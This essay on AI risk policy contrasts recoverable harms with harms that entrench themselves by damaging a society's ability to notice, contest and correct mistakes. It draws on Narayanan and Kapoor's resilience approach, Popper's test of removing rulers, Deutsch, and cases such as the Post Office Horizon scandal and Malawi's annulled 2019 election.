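# Recoverable and self-entrenching harms: the capacity to correct errors as a test for AI risk strategy

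## Why a resilience strategy needs to tell harms apart

A resilience strategy for AI prepares a society to absorb and recover from harm, and relies less on keeping dangerous systems out of people's hands. Recovery depends on correction capacity, which is a society's ability to notice a mistake, identify its cause, contest it, decide to change course and carry out the change. Courts, elections, newspapers, inspectors and independent experts supply much of this capacity. Some harms reduce this capacity, while others leave it intact. Concern for correction capacity goes back at least to the philosopher Karl Popper, who judged a political system by whether citizens can dismiss their government without bloodshed.

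In one hypothetical case, attackers break into the computer systems of a country's hospitals and shut them down for a week. Deaths, cancelled operations, diverted ambulances and repairs bring the damage to $500 million. In another, a few software suppliers quietly arrange for people friendly to them to run the agency that investigates cyberattacks. The new managers drop the government's claims against the suppliers, which costs the public $500 million, but they keep the agency's staff, website and annual report. The two harms are equal if measured by their cost at the end of the month.

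The hospital attack is visible within hours. Doctors see that their computers are down, journalists report the disruption, and investigators trace how the attackers got in. Other hospitals fix the weakness the investigators identify, legislators fund offline copies of patient records, and the next attack of that kind does less damage. A harm is recoverable if it leaves the capacity to correct errors intact, even if some losses, such as the deaths of patients, are permanent.

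The capture of the agency causes no public alarm. When the next attack comes, the agency blames a careless clerk. Hospitals go on using the faulty software, reporters have no finding to quote, and a legislator who suspects something has little evidence. This is a capacity-reducing harm, and it becomes self-entrenching to the extent that it weakens the means needed to reverse it. Here it is partly self-entrenching, because the agency itself is best placed to discover a cover-up in cybersecurity, though an auditor or a whistleblower could still expose it. The order of events also matters. The hospitals recover well in the first story because an honest agency investigates. If the capture comes first, the country learns much less from the same attack, even though the bill is the same.

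The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that reviewed major cyber incidents in the United States, offers a loose real parallel. According to Lawfare, the board found in one review that an intrusion was preventable, and it criticized Microsoft's security culture. It had started reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecom networks, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards in January 2025. Katie Moussouris, a former member, told Axios in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that new members would probably have to start from scratch. The interview notes would survive, but in her experience only someone who had been in the room could turn them into a report. The Record later noted that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had repeatedly asked why the government did not know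 more about Salt Typhoon.

The parallel is loose because the dismissals were public, senators protested, and the board had real faults. Government Executive (2025) described worries about conflicts of interest and reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a board member, thought the board was unsustainable in its existing form. Some telecom companies had refused to share details with it, and Alperovitch wanted a new version with the power to compel them. So the board might have learned little about Salt Typhoon even if it had finished its inquiry. A Homeland Security official also promised to reconstitute the board "at the right time", and the executive order behind it stayed in force. The result was a loss of knowledge, perhaps temporary, rather than capture. Still, stopping the inquiry did almost no immediate harm, so a count of immediate damage would have missed that loss.

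### What resilience means

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for meeting AI risk through resilience. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool like electricity or the internet, which may transform the economy but which people can keep under control, rather than as a superintelligence that escapes control. They doubt that experts will soon agree on which picture is right, so they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

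In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) define resilience in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change a lot under pressure, but it keeps its core values and functions. Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three older ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis estimates dangers in advance and reduces them to an acceptable level. Precaution restricts a technology until someone has shown it to be safe, and liability makes the responsible party pay after harm occurs. Resilience also takes effect afterwards, but people have to plan it beforehand, as when an engineer installs a backup system that will start only if the main one fails.

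Marchant and Stevens distinguish between limiting damage and recovering from it. In their example, a storm hits a local electricity network, and the two dimensions are how few households lose power and how fast the company reconnects them. The example assumes that the repair crews can still work after the storm. If the storm also knocked out the control room and the crews' radios, a network with sturdy lines might take longer to restore power than one with weaker lines whose crews could still work.

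Some of the tools that Marchant and Stevens recommend depend on this assumption more than others. Stockpiles and redundant systems need fairly little judgment once they are in place. But periodic reviews, monitoring of products after sale, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them work only if an agency reads the evidence honestly and someone acts on it. In the invented case, the captured agency could keep holding periodic reviews for years without correcting the harm.

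Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience slightly more broadly to include prevention, meaning lowering the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden jump in attackers' capabilities, does any harm. Neither this definition nor the narrower one distinguishes good systems from bad ones. A captured agency that survives a scandal with its structure and functions unchanged also counts as resilient, so anyone who recommends resilience has to specify what it should preserve.

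Resilience also varies from place to place. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability to AI-related risks, its capacity to cope with them and its capacity to adapt. If resilience can differ between countries, it can also decline within one, and some harms may cause that decline.

### Four groups of measures, and the alternative

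Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many proposals for resilience into four groups:

- Measures for society at large, which protect the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and equitable labor markets.
- Groundwork for technical defenses and sound policy: research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
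- Defenses worth having whatever AI turns into, among them early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI themselves.
- Measures that spread AI and its oversight more widely, through competition, open release of models, access for defenders, and several regulators in place of one.

They call the first three "no regret" policies. They acknowledge that the fourth, which helps if AI is normal technology, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously for now and stay ready to change course, which depends on a government being able to notice that the trajectory has changed.

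They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licenses for building models and bans on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). They think such limits are hard to enforce and leave society exposed when the one barrier fails. Nonproliferation also puts control as high as possible, with governments and model developers, while resilience usually leaves it with the organizations and people who use the systems. In the hospital attack, nonproliferation would mean trying to keep the attackers from getting a capable model, while resilience would mean hardening the hospitals and rehearsing their recovery. Neither approach clearly addresses the case of the suppliers who placed their friends in the agency, since they may not have needed a powerful model.

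In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals among the systems that lack adequate defenses, and ask why governments have invested so little in resilience. They answer that resilience takes a great deal of ordinary government work. Legislators have to pass laws and find the money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to spread warnings quickly to thousands of schools, clinics and small businesses. They do not think the US federal government is good at this, and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. They propose repairing normal policymaking. But if the strategy needs competent public institutions, harms to those institutions also weaken the defense against all other harms, in addition to the direct damage they do.

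### Time to adapt

All this takes years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough time. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development, adoption, and diffusion through society, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades. Electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around the production line. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be even slower where mistakes do serious harm. For example, of about fifty ways in which organizations predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, most relied on decades-old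 statistical techniques.

That evidence dates from early 2025 or before, and one part of the premise, that AI diffuses slowly in high-consequence settings, now looks weaker. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky wrote in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026), a study of American critical infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport and communications. They expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course as AI displaces human workers, and they want safeguards now, before fixes become too expensive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still defend the broader thesis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but hold that human and organizational change will set the pace of society's transformation.

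Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will spread slowly through the economy, some harms do not depend on that spread. They point out that an attacker can do damage without waiting for organizations to adopt it. The same seems true of a faction that wants to bring an agency under its control or flood an election campaign with fabrications. Gradual change can also be harder to notice than sudden change. A hospital closure is on the news that evening, but a newspaper's loss of two reporters a year may never be reported.

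### The risks at the top of the list

Telling harms apart matters more if damage to institutions is a major part of AI risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it is. Alongside accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user), they describe a class of systemic risks that fall short of catastrophe: entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse labor conditions, rising inequality, concentration of power, a weaker free press, unreliable public information, declining social trust, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. If AI is normal technology, they write, these become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks, because they come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. They consider such risks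 extremely serious, though unlikely to be existential.

The list mixes two kinds of harm. Job losses and bad working conditions hurt people directly, but a country with a working press, free elections and honest courts can respond to them. A declining press, democratic backsliding and concentrated power damage that ability to respond. Some entries do both, as inequality does when it lets the rich buy political influence.

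Social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a warning, shows that correction can stall even when no agency has been captured. Researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. By contrast, when a self-driving car hits someone, the product's role is fairly clear and the company's reputation suffers at once. Weaker journalism and less independent research would make the causes of social media's harms even harder to establish.

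Resilience may not work against harms that damage the means of recovery. *AI as Normal Technology* presented resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer about its important role against diffuse risks as well. Their first group of measures already includes protecting the foundations of democracy, so they seem to have considered harms of this kind. Any disagreement with them is about priority and method.

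A resilience strategy has to divide money and attention between needs such as offline backups for hospitals and support for courts, local newspapers and independent investigators. It also has to decide when to respond to harm and when to act in advance, which is harder. Resilience, as Marchant and Stevens describe it, lets a technology go ahead and deals with the damage that appears, which suits harms that someone will see and report. Marchant and Stevens also say that the case for acting in advance is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Whether the capture of an investigating agency is such a risk depends on how hard the lost capacity is to rebuild and who is left to rebuild it.

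## Popper's test: can bad rulers be removed without violence?

Popper considered the problem of correction for a whole state. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) to defend democracy against totalitarian movements. He considered its most important point to be the test of whether bad rulers can be dismissed without bloodshed, or removability for short. Four decades later he complained that readers seldom understood this point, and he made it again in two essays, *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987) for Der Spiegel and *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988) for The Economist.

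### The argument

Popper says one need only assume that governments "are not always good or wise" to see why rulers need controls. Anyone who accepts that good rulers are hard to find has a reason to prepare for bad ones. Popper's own opinion is harsher, that rulers have rarely been above average in morals or intellect and have often been below it, but his argument doesn't rely on it.

According to Popper, most political philosophers from Plato to Marx asked instead who should rule, and they answered the wisest, the people or the industrial workers. These answers leave open what to do when the chosen rulers turn out badly, though they sound convincing because nobody would propose rule by the greatest fool. They also encourage the idea that whoever gets power can do almost anything with it. Popper thinks this is factually wrong, since even the strongest tyrant depends on secret police and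 henchmen and has to make concessions to other powers. If power always has limits, people can try to design those limits.

So Popper replaces the question. In 1945 he asks how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not cause too much damage. In 1988 he asks how to set up a state so that its citizens can get rid of bad rulers without violence. The earlier question is broader because it covers not only elections, which can remove a ruler, but also courts, which can limit the damage during a ruler's term by striking down a decree.

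Popper distinguishes two types of government. Citizens can remove the first type without bloodshed, for example in a general election, and social traditions make it hard for those in power to destroy the institutions that allow this. The second type can be removed only by a successful revolution, which Popper says means "in most cases, not at all". He calls the first type democracy and the second tyranny or dictatorship, but he doesn't care much about the names. If someone swapped them, he writes, he would simply say he favored "tyranny".

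All modern democracies use what Popper considers the simplest means of dismissal, a majority vote. He writes of such a vote, "We do not even say that it will usually be right." He still prefers it to dictatorship, because he thinks a bad policy that people can work peacefully to change is better than submission to a tyrant, however wise. Even a benevolent dictator takes away everyone else's responsibility and may fail to recognize an equally benevolent successor. A government that voters can throw out also has a strong incentive to keep them content.

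Elections alone do not meet the test. Popper gives the example of a majority under six feet tall who vote that the minority over six feet shall pay all the taxes. The example comes from a later chapter, on Marxism. *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo, reproduces the seven rules for democratic parties from that chapter. A democracy has to limit the rulers' powers and protect the institutions through which a minority can work for peaceful change. If the rulers fail to safeguard those institutions, Popper calls their rule a tyranny, even if most people voted for it. So a government that wins every election fairly but closes the opposition's newspapers fails the test.

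Institutions also need people who make them work. "Institutions are like fortresses," Popper writes. "They must be well designed and manned." The captured cyberattack agency kept its staff and its annual report even though others had taken control of it. Popper is less helpful on this problem than on elections. He concedes in both essays that citizens can hardly hold bureaucrats to account, if at all, and a vote that replaces a government may leave an agency's managers in place.

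### The paradox of democracy

Plato raised the problem that a majority might want a tyrant to rule. Popper calls this the paradox of democracy and says that it has happened several times. A believer in majority rule then cannot act consistently, because the principle requires them to oppose the tyrant, who will end majority rule, and also to obey the tyrant, whom the majority chose. Popper thinks every theory that gives someone final authority has the same flaw. The wisest ruler might wisely decide that the best person should rule instead, and the best person might hand power to the majority.

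Popper avoids the contradiction because he never claimed that the majority has a right to rule. He starts from a decision to resist tyranny, and he values elections as a reasonably effective protection against it. A democrat in this sense accepts the result of a vote because doing so keeps the institutions working, but can still think the result is wrong and campaign to reverse it. If a majority votes to destroy the institutions, the democrat has no duty to approve and learns only that no protection is foolproof. Popper wrote in 1988 that no majority, however large, should have the power to abandon the rule of law that makes it possible to dismiss rulers. In the chapter on Marxism he wrote that a constitution should rule out only one type of legal change, the type that would endanger its democratic character.

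This exception already distinguishes recoverable harms from self-entrenching ones. Suppose a majority votes for a tariff that ruins the country's exporters. Some of the firms will never reopen, but their owners can complain, economists can trace the losses, and the next majority can repeal the tariff. Now suppose a majority votes to cancel all future elections, and nobody loses any money that year. If this was a mistake, the voters no longer have a peaceful way to undo it. Popper would allow the tariff and forbid the cancellation, although the tariff does far more damage at first, because only the cancellation removes the means of correcting mistakes.

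Popper's further reason for the exception is that if democracy goes, all rights go with it, and any economic advantages that people still enjoy continue only "on sufferance". For example, a pension that a dictator pays is less secure than the same pension in a democracy, because the pensioners have no peaceful way to remove a dictator who stops paying it. But Popper's claim about rights is too sweeping if it means that subjects of a dictatorship never have any rights in practice.

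The exception is harder to put into practice. Most constitutions let a large enough majority, often two thirds or three quarters, change almost anything. Popper noticed that such clauses fit neither theory, because they obstruct a simple majority but still allow a vote against democracy. Other constitutions put some provisions beyond amendment, as Germany's Basic Law does with its core democratic principles. *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* cites a count by Roznai, who found unamendable provisions in 76 of the 143 constitutions enacted between 1989 and 2013. Many of these provisions may protect something other than the power to remove rulers, so the count shows how common the technique is, not how many countries follow Popper.

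Britain, one of Popper's favorite examples, has nothing of the kind. The writer Samuel Kuypers (2026) points out in *The Cost of Bad Rulers* that its Parliament cannot bind itself, so a bare majority could legally abolish elections. Only traditions prevent this. Some theorists favor this arrangement. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* describes their argument that democratic majorities should decide what the law is because people disagree deeply about values. Popper could answer that majorities should decide every law except those that allow the next majority to decide.

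Someone still has to judge which changes endanger democracy, and that power is dangerous too. In a note to the chapter on Plato, Popper claims a right to suppress intolerant movements, by force if necessary, but he thinks it very unwise to use this right while argument and public opinion can keep them in check. A government that wants to stay in power has a reason to claim that argument and public opinion are no longer enough. It can then ban its strongest opponents in the name of protecting democracy, which makes the protection itself a self-entrenching harm.

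The rule also works best on sudden changes. Hardly anyone would mistake cancelling all elections for ordinary policy, but a government can instead postpone one local election, redraw some districts and cut the budget of a broadcaster that criticizes it. Each of these steps may have an innocent explanation, and voters can reverse any one of them. A country moving from one of Popper's two types of government to the other does not fit easily into either.

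Removing a government peacefully also doesn't always protect the means of removing the next one. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* discusses what happens when the politicians who lose power are the ones who believe in democracy. That change of government passes Popper's test, but it may be the last one that does. Popper knew of this danger, and one of his seven rules is that the designers of institutions should assume that antidemocratic tendencies may exist among the ruled as well as among the rulers. The next government must therefore be removable too.

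### What removability demands of an electoral system

Popper uses proportional representation, which gives each party seats in line with its share of the vote, to show that his theory makes a practical difference. He asks how the system affects the formation of governments and, above all, their removal. He rejects the premise that democracy means rule by the people, which would require parliament to mirror the people as closely as possible and so seems to lead to proportional representation.

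Suppose a party governs alone with 52% of the vote and a similar share of seats. At the next election it falls to 44%, while its main rival gets 40% and a small party 16%. Most people have now voted against the government, but it can make a pact with the small party and stay in power under the same leader. Popper says that such outcomes are common where coalitions are the rule, and that they affect how people vote. When several parties share power, each can blame the others for a bad decision, so voters get used to holding nobody responsible. They see a loss of five or ten percent as a dip in popularity, when Popper thinks they should see it as a verdict of guilty.

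Popper thinks a system with two large parties works better. Voters know who was in charge, and a clear defeat forces the losers to examine their ideas, perhaps frantically if they lose two or three times in a row. He also wants the opposition to be as good and strong as possible, since otherwise people will keep a bad government because nothing else looks better. To remove bad rulers, then, voters need to know who governed and have a better alternative, as well as the legal right to vote the government out.

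Part of a good reply comes from Popper's own essays. He counts a vote in a sitting parliament as a proper way to bring down a government, and a coalition can fall this way when a partner leaves mid-term. In Germany in 1982, the Free Democrats abandoned Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and helped the opposition put Helmut Kohl in office. Popper objects that a small party can do this without asking the voters, but in this case the voters kept the new coalition in power at an election five months later. Popper also lists Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which all use proportional representation, among his very good examples of democracies.

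Coalitions can also correct a policy while the government stays in office, since a partner can threaten to leave unless the government withdraws the policy. A new party can bring a neglected complaint into parliament. Popper grants that a third party may greatly improve the performance of the two big ones, but he worries about having five or six.

Two-party systems can also obscure responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* objects that Popper ignored divided government in the United States, where one party seldom controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, so voters have trouble knowing whom to blame. The British system can also keep a government in office when most voters want a change. If the governing party gets 40% in every constituency and two opposition parties get 35% and 25%, the government wins every seat even though 60% of voters chose another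 party.

Popper said that he mainly wanted to restart the debate over proportional representation, and he did not advise all democracies to give it up. His complaint that it blurs responsibility still has some force, since no federal election in Germany had removed every governing party at once until 1998. But Popper's test does not settle which electoral system is better, because a government can survive a vote that went against it under either one.

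### Does removing a government correct its errors?

A country can change its government peacefully at every election and still learn nothing, because voters may punish the wrong people. Suppose a drought ruins the harvest and farmers vote out a government that handled it well. The new government learns only that droughts hurt incumbents, and it may abandon the measures that were working.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on voters' judgment. Suppose half of all governments are bad, and at each election voters remove 60% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Then 60% of the governments they remove are bad, which is slightly better than chance. If voters respond only to the weather, they might remove half of each group. Half of the removed governments would then be bad, the same as if coin tosses had decided the elections.

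However, even elections decided by coin toss would do some good. A government would serve two terms on average, while a dictator may serve for life. This benefit requires very little from voters, as long as the losers leave office. It is the core of Popper's case, because he mainly wants to avoid a ruler whom nobody can remove.

His claim about incentives also requires that a government's risk of removal depend on how it behaves. In the first version of the example, a bad government that reforms itself cuts its risk of removal from 60% to 40%. In the second version, the risk stays at 50% whatever the government does, so it has no electoral reason to improve. Even attentive voters can only react to what they know, and a government may find it easier to hide its mistakes than to fix them. If the captured agency keeps blaming careless clerks, voters have no reason to blame the politicians who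 allowed the capture.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper's theory of democracy does not rely on a well-informed public. That seems right for avoiding tyranny. But in his note on the paradoxes, Popper recommends majority voting together with institutions that keep the public well informed, and he needs those institutions if he wants elections to correct mistakes as well. The ability to remove rulers is therefore only one part of correction capacity. It lets people act on a judgment that a government has failed, but the quality of that judgment depends on the press, independent experts and others who find things out.

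We also need to explain why losing rulers leave peacefully, since a president who loses an election usually still commands the army that night. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013) models a case where nothing forces the loser to accept the result. The election gives citizens and the ruler a public signal of the government's popularity, though the signal is noisy and open to fraud, and the ruler then decides whether to leave. In the model, governments tend to leave according to a fixed electoral rule when elections are very informative and citizens are not too polarized. Otherwise a ruler may still leave after a bad enough result, but that threshold need not match the legal one. If the model is right, a ruler who corrupts the count or divides the public becomes harder to remove peacefully, even if the constitution stays the same.

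Voting out one government does not guarantee that voters can remove the next. *The Calculus of Democratization and Development* (2017) looked at 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and at how an index of liberal democracy moved around a first change of power through elections. In one group of countries the index surged and then fell back, and the study describes the change of power there as swapping one party's chosen dictator for another's. The study is small, and an index cannot show why these countries slid back, but the pattern fits the worry about electing people who do not intend to leave office.

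Kuypers wants the test to cover everything that makes bad rulers hard to replace, including violence. He argues that a peaceful procedure can still be slow, wasteful or badly informed, so a good system should make replacement as easy as possible, in companies and families as well as in governments. Removability then becomes a matter of degree, which helps with countries that Popper's two types do not describe well. Kuypers also favors decentralization and private industry for this reason, because dissatisfied customers can leave a badly run company more easily than voters can replace the head of a nationalized one.

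But easy replacement is desirable only if the right people can do the replacing. Popper's test is about whether the ruled can dismiss their rulers. Judges, auditors and members of investigating panels make decisions too, and a government that could easily replace them would soon have no critics among them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for instance, was dismissed quickly and peacefully. Inspectors should be hard for the people they inspect to remove, partly because this helps voters keep their power to remove a government easily.

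### Deutsch's extension to all knowledge

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, extends the idea beyond politics in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks the question "Who should rule?" rests on the same mistake as the belief that scientists derive theories from observations. In each case, people look for a source that will guarantee the right answer in advance. Since no source can do this, Deutsch recommends asking how to detect and remove errors. He judges a political system by how easy it is to find out that a leader or policy is bad, to persuade others of this, and to remove the leader or policy without violence. This adds detection and persuasion to Popper's definition, which mentions only removal.

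Deutsch also asks why anyone would want to make their own favorite leaders easier to remove. He answers that people have to expect their knowledge to grow. If they thought future choices would be no better than present ones, they would do well to make their present institutions as permanent as possible.

He develops the point in an imaginary dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes. Hermes supposes that the Athenians become convinced that theft is a virtue and repeal the laws against it. Farmers and craftsmen can no longer produce anything worth stealing, and people starve. At first the Athenians decide that there is too little theft and encourage more. But the hunger continues, a few people begin to doubt the theory, and they argue with the others until a majority opposes theft again. Hermes then supposes that the Athenians had instead banned debate, philosophy and elections, so that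 doubters could no longer persuade anyone. Socrates calls the ban "a rare and deadly sort of error: it prevents itself from being undone". Hermes says more cautiously that it at least makes recovery immensely more difficult.

The two errors differ in the same way as the hospital attack and the captured agency, but Deutsch's example is more extreme because the recoverable error causes a famine. It also shows that a society still able to correct its errors can make things worse before it makes them better.

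Socrates then wonders whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes could be the only moral imperative, from which all the others follow. Hermes does not answer the question. The quotation website Quotewise lists this thought under Deutsch's name without the surrounding conversation, which makes it look more like a settled doctrine than it is.

If so, everything else that is wrong must be wrong because it damages the capacity to correct errors. Readers argued about this on the forum LessWrong, under *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book. One worried that, on Deutsch's view, half of humanity could die tomorrow without any loss, as long as a few survivors could read instructions and start again. Another called this a gross misinterpretation, saying that Deutsch believes in individual rights and that cutting off the means of creating knowledge is wrong at every level,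 from the individual to the nation.

The reply explains why murder is wrong on Deutsch's view, since a dead person can no longer correct anything. But the reason is odd, as if the main thing wrong with killing a child were the loss of the child's future criticisms. The reply works even less well for cruelty that doesn't impair anyone's ability to think and argue. If a guard beats a prisoner who recovers fully, the beating is still wrong, even though it may not have destroyed any means of correction.

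The story about theft also has an internal difficulty. The Athenians discover their mistake because people are starving, but starvation counts as a sign of error only if it is already bad. The duty to keep debate open does not explain why starvation is bad. Deutsch could answer that people's ideas about what is bad are also guesses, which they improve through criticism. That may be how people come to know that suffering is bad, but it does not follow that suffering is bad because it interferes with criticism.

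Popper did not try to reduce ethics to one rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that politics should aim to reduce suffering, because suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, while nobody who is already doing well has a similar claim to be made happier. He named poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease as targets. Such suffering is a reason to act whether or not it damages anyone's ability to correct mistakes.

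Popper did say that reformers should make preserving democracy their first consideration in any particular struggle, because otherwise the antidemocratic tendencies that are always present may bring it down. But it is still one consideration among several, and they sometimes conflict. A government that postpones an election for three months during an epidemic may save lives, but it also weakens voters' power to dismiss it. On Popper's view, the government has strong reasons both for and against the delay, and it has to explain why the delay is necessary and when it will end. If protecting the means of correction were the only imperative, saving lives would matter only to the extent that deaths made mistakes harder to correct.

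## What correction capacity consists of, and when a harm entrenches itself

To correct a mistake, people have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and contest the policy or official account behind it. Then someone has to decide to change course, and someone has to carry out the change. Dismissing a government is only one part of this process. Malawi completed all five steps within thirteen months of its May 2019 presidential election. Britain needed about twenty years to deal with Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, largely because the process stalled at finding the cause.

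### The five steps

Journalists, auditors, inspectors, statistical offices, whistleblowers and the people affected notice many of the harms. In Malawi, voters and party monitors saw that someone had altered tally sheets with correction fluid, after several groups of international observers had approved the voting. A harm goes unnoticed when people mistake it for ordinary bad luck. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a sociology of law article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2024, divides the early life of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A factory worker who thinks a cough caused by dust is due to age never names it as an injury, so the case never reaches a court.

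Accident investigators, scientists, coroners and courts look for causes. Judges in Malawi spent months hearing evidence about what had gone wrong with the vote count. In Britain, the people who ran local post offices noticed at once that their accounts were short, but the Post Office blamed them rather than its software. The Post Office owned the system, investigated the shortfalls and brought most of the prosecutions itself. More than 900 people faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015.

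Contesting means challenging a policy or an official account before someone who has to respond, as opposition parties, defense lawyers, trade unions, newspapers and protesters do. Two losing candidates in Malawi petitioned the court, and their supporters demonstrated for months. Contesting fails when it costs too much or when the other side holds the evidence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, so the accused had to find a fault in software they could not inspect.

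Voters, legislators, judges and company boards decide whether to change course, and they may also replace those in charge. Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled the election in February 2020 and ordered a new one, and the head of the electoral commission resigned that May. This step fails when the people with the power to decide gain from the mistake, or when many of them can block a change and none can impose it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of smoking, where measures came decades after the harm was widely understood.

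Civil servants, police, engineers and budget offices have to carry out a decision to correct an error. Malawians voted again in June 2020, and the president lost and left office. Other decisions go largely unenforced for years. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but ten years later only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

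People sometimes take the steps in a different order. In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had fully established why the planes went down. The grounding prevented further crashes while it lasted, but regulators had to know the cause before letting the plane fly again.

### Broken steps and substitutes

A lasting correction usually needs all five steps, so doing one very well does not make up for failing at another. Suppose each step succeeds nine times out of ten once the earlier ones have succeeded. People then correct about 59% of mistakes. If investigators find the cause only one time in ten, the figure falls to about 7%, and even perfect journalists, lawyers, voters and officials could raise it only to 10%. If the other steps still succeed nine times out of ten, adding a second investigator who finds the cause in half the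 cases the first one misses raises the figure to about 36%.

Such substitutes exist. China's aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX two days before the American regulator did. In the Horizon affair, the magazine Computer Weekly published several accused postmasters' stories in 2009. Later, 555 claimants pooled their resources in a civil case that exposed the software's faults in 2019.

Outsiders who can take over one step of correction, such as exposing wrongdoing, may still be unable to take the next, such as removing the person responsible. In 2015, Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, came under suspicion over money missing from a state investment fund, 1MDB. He replaced the attorney general, and the new one cleared him. The Wall Street Journal and Sarawak Report, a website run from London, kept publishing what they found, and the US Justice Department traced much of the money. None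 of them could remove Najib from office. Malaysian voters did so in 2018, and a Malaysian court convicted him two years later. If he had been able to cancel that election, the foreign reporters would have documented a mistake that nobody could correct.

A substitute also has to be independent of whatever broke the original. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) warns that AI agents that look independent may share an underlying model and make the same errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. Two newspapers with one owner have a similar problem, as does a second regulator that gets all its data from the first.

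### Two related accounts from AI safety

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the damage expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. A society adapts by repeating three steps. It identifies and assesses risks, does the same for possible responses, and then implements the best responses and measures how well they work. A society with a strong capacity to do this is resilient.

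The computer scientists Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, study AI systems that organizations already use. They argue that some of the most serious failures "degrade correction", because they weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise have caught the errors. They want errors to remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. The two accounts match the five steps only roughly:

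| Step of correction | Closest part of the cycle in Bernardi and colleagues | Closest property in Kasneci and Kasneci |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Identifying and assessing risks | Visible |
| Finding the cause | Identifying and assessing risks | Visible |
| Contesting | No separate part | Contestable |
| Deciding | Assessing possible responses | No separate property |
| Carrying out the change | Implementing responses and measuring them | Recoverable |

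The adaptation cycle starts earlier than the five steps, since it includes forecasting harms that have not happened yet. It also continues after a government has acted, when someone measures the result and the cycle begins again. Correction needs to repeat too, because the remedy may be a mistake.

But the cycle has no separate place for conflict. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why a society might not act on a known risk: too little shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. All three fit a society that wants to solve its problem but can't. The Post Office's managers, by contrast, had a strong interest in not finding the cause. Bernardi and colleagues do recommend protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess AI companies, which would help in such a case. Still, the cycle describes preparing for a flood better than regaining control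 of an agency from the companies it investigates.

Kasneci and Kasneci come closer to this problem with what they call "fictional human oversight". For example, a bank might require an employee to approve every loan decision that an AI system recommends, but give the employee ten seconds for each and none of the evidence. If the employee approves nearly everything, the system may be very good, or the employee may have stopped checking. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Such a test could also expose a captured agency that looks intact from outside.

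They also add containment, which has no counterpart among the five steps. Grounding an aircraft or switching off an AI system limits the damage while people work out what went wrong, but does not itself correct the error. Kasneci and Kasneci present all this as a way of organizing existing research and do not estimate how common such failures are.

### Three definitions

Classifying a harm requires comparing a society's correction capacity after the harm with what it would have been without the harm, counting any substitutes that work.

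- A harm is recoverable if people remain as able as they would have been to take all five steps.
- A harm is capacity-reducing if, for at least some mistakes, people become less likely to complete the five steps or take longer to do so.
- A capacity-reducing harm is self-entrenching if it is one of those mistakes itself, so that it makes its own reversal less likely or slower.

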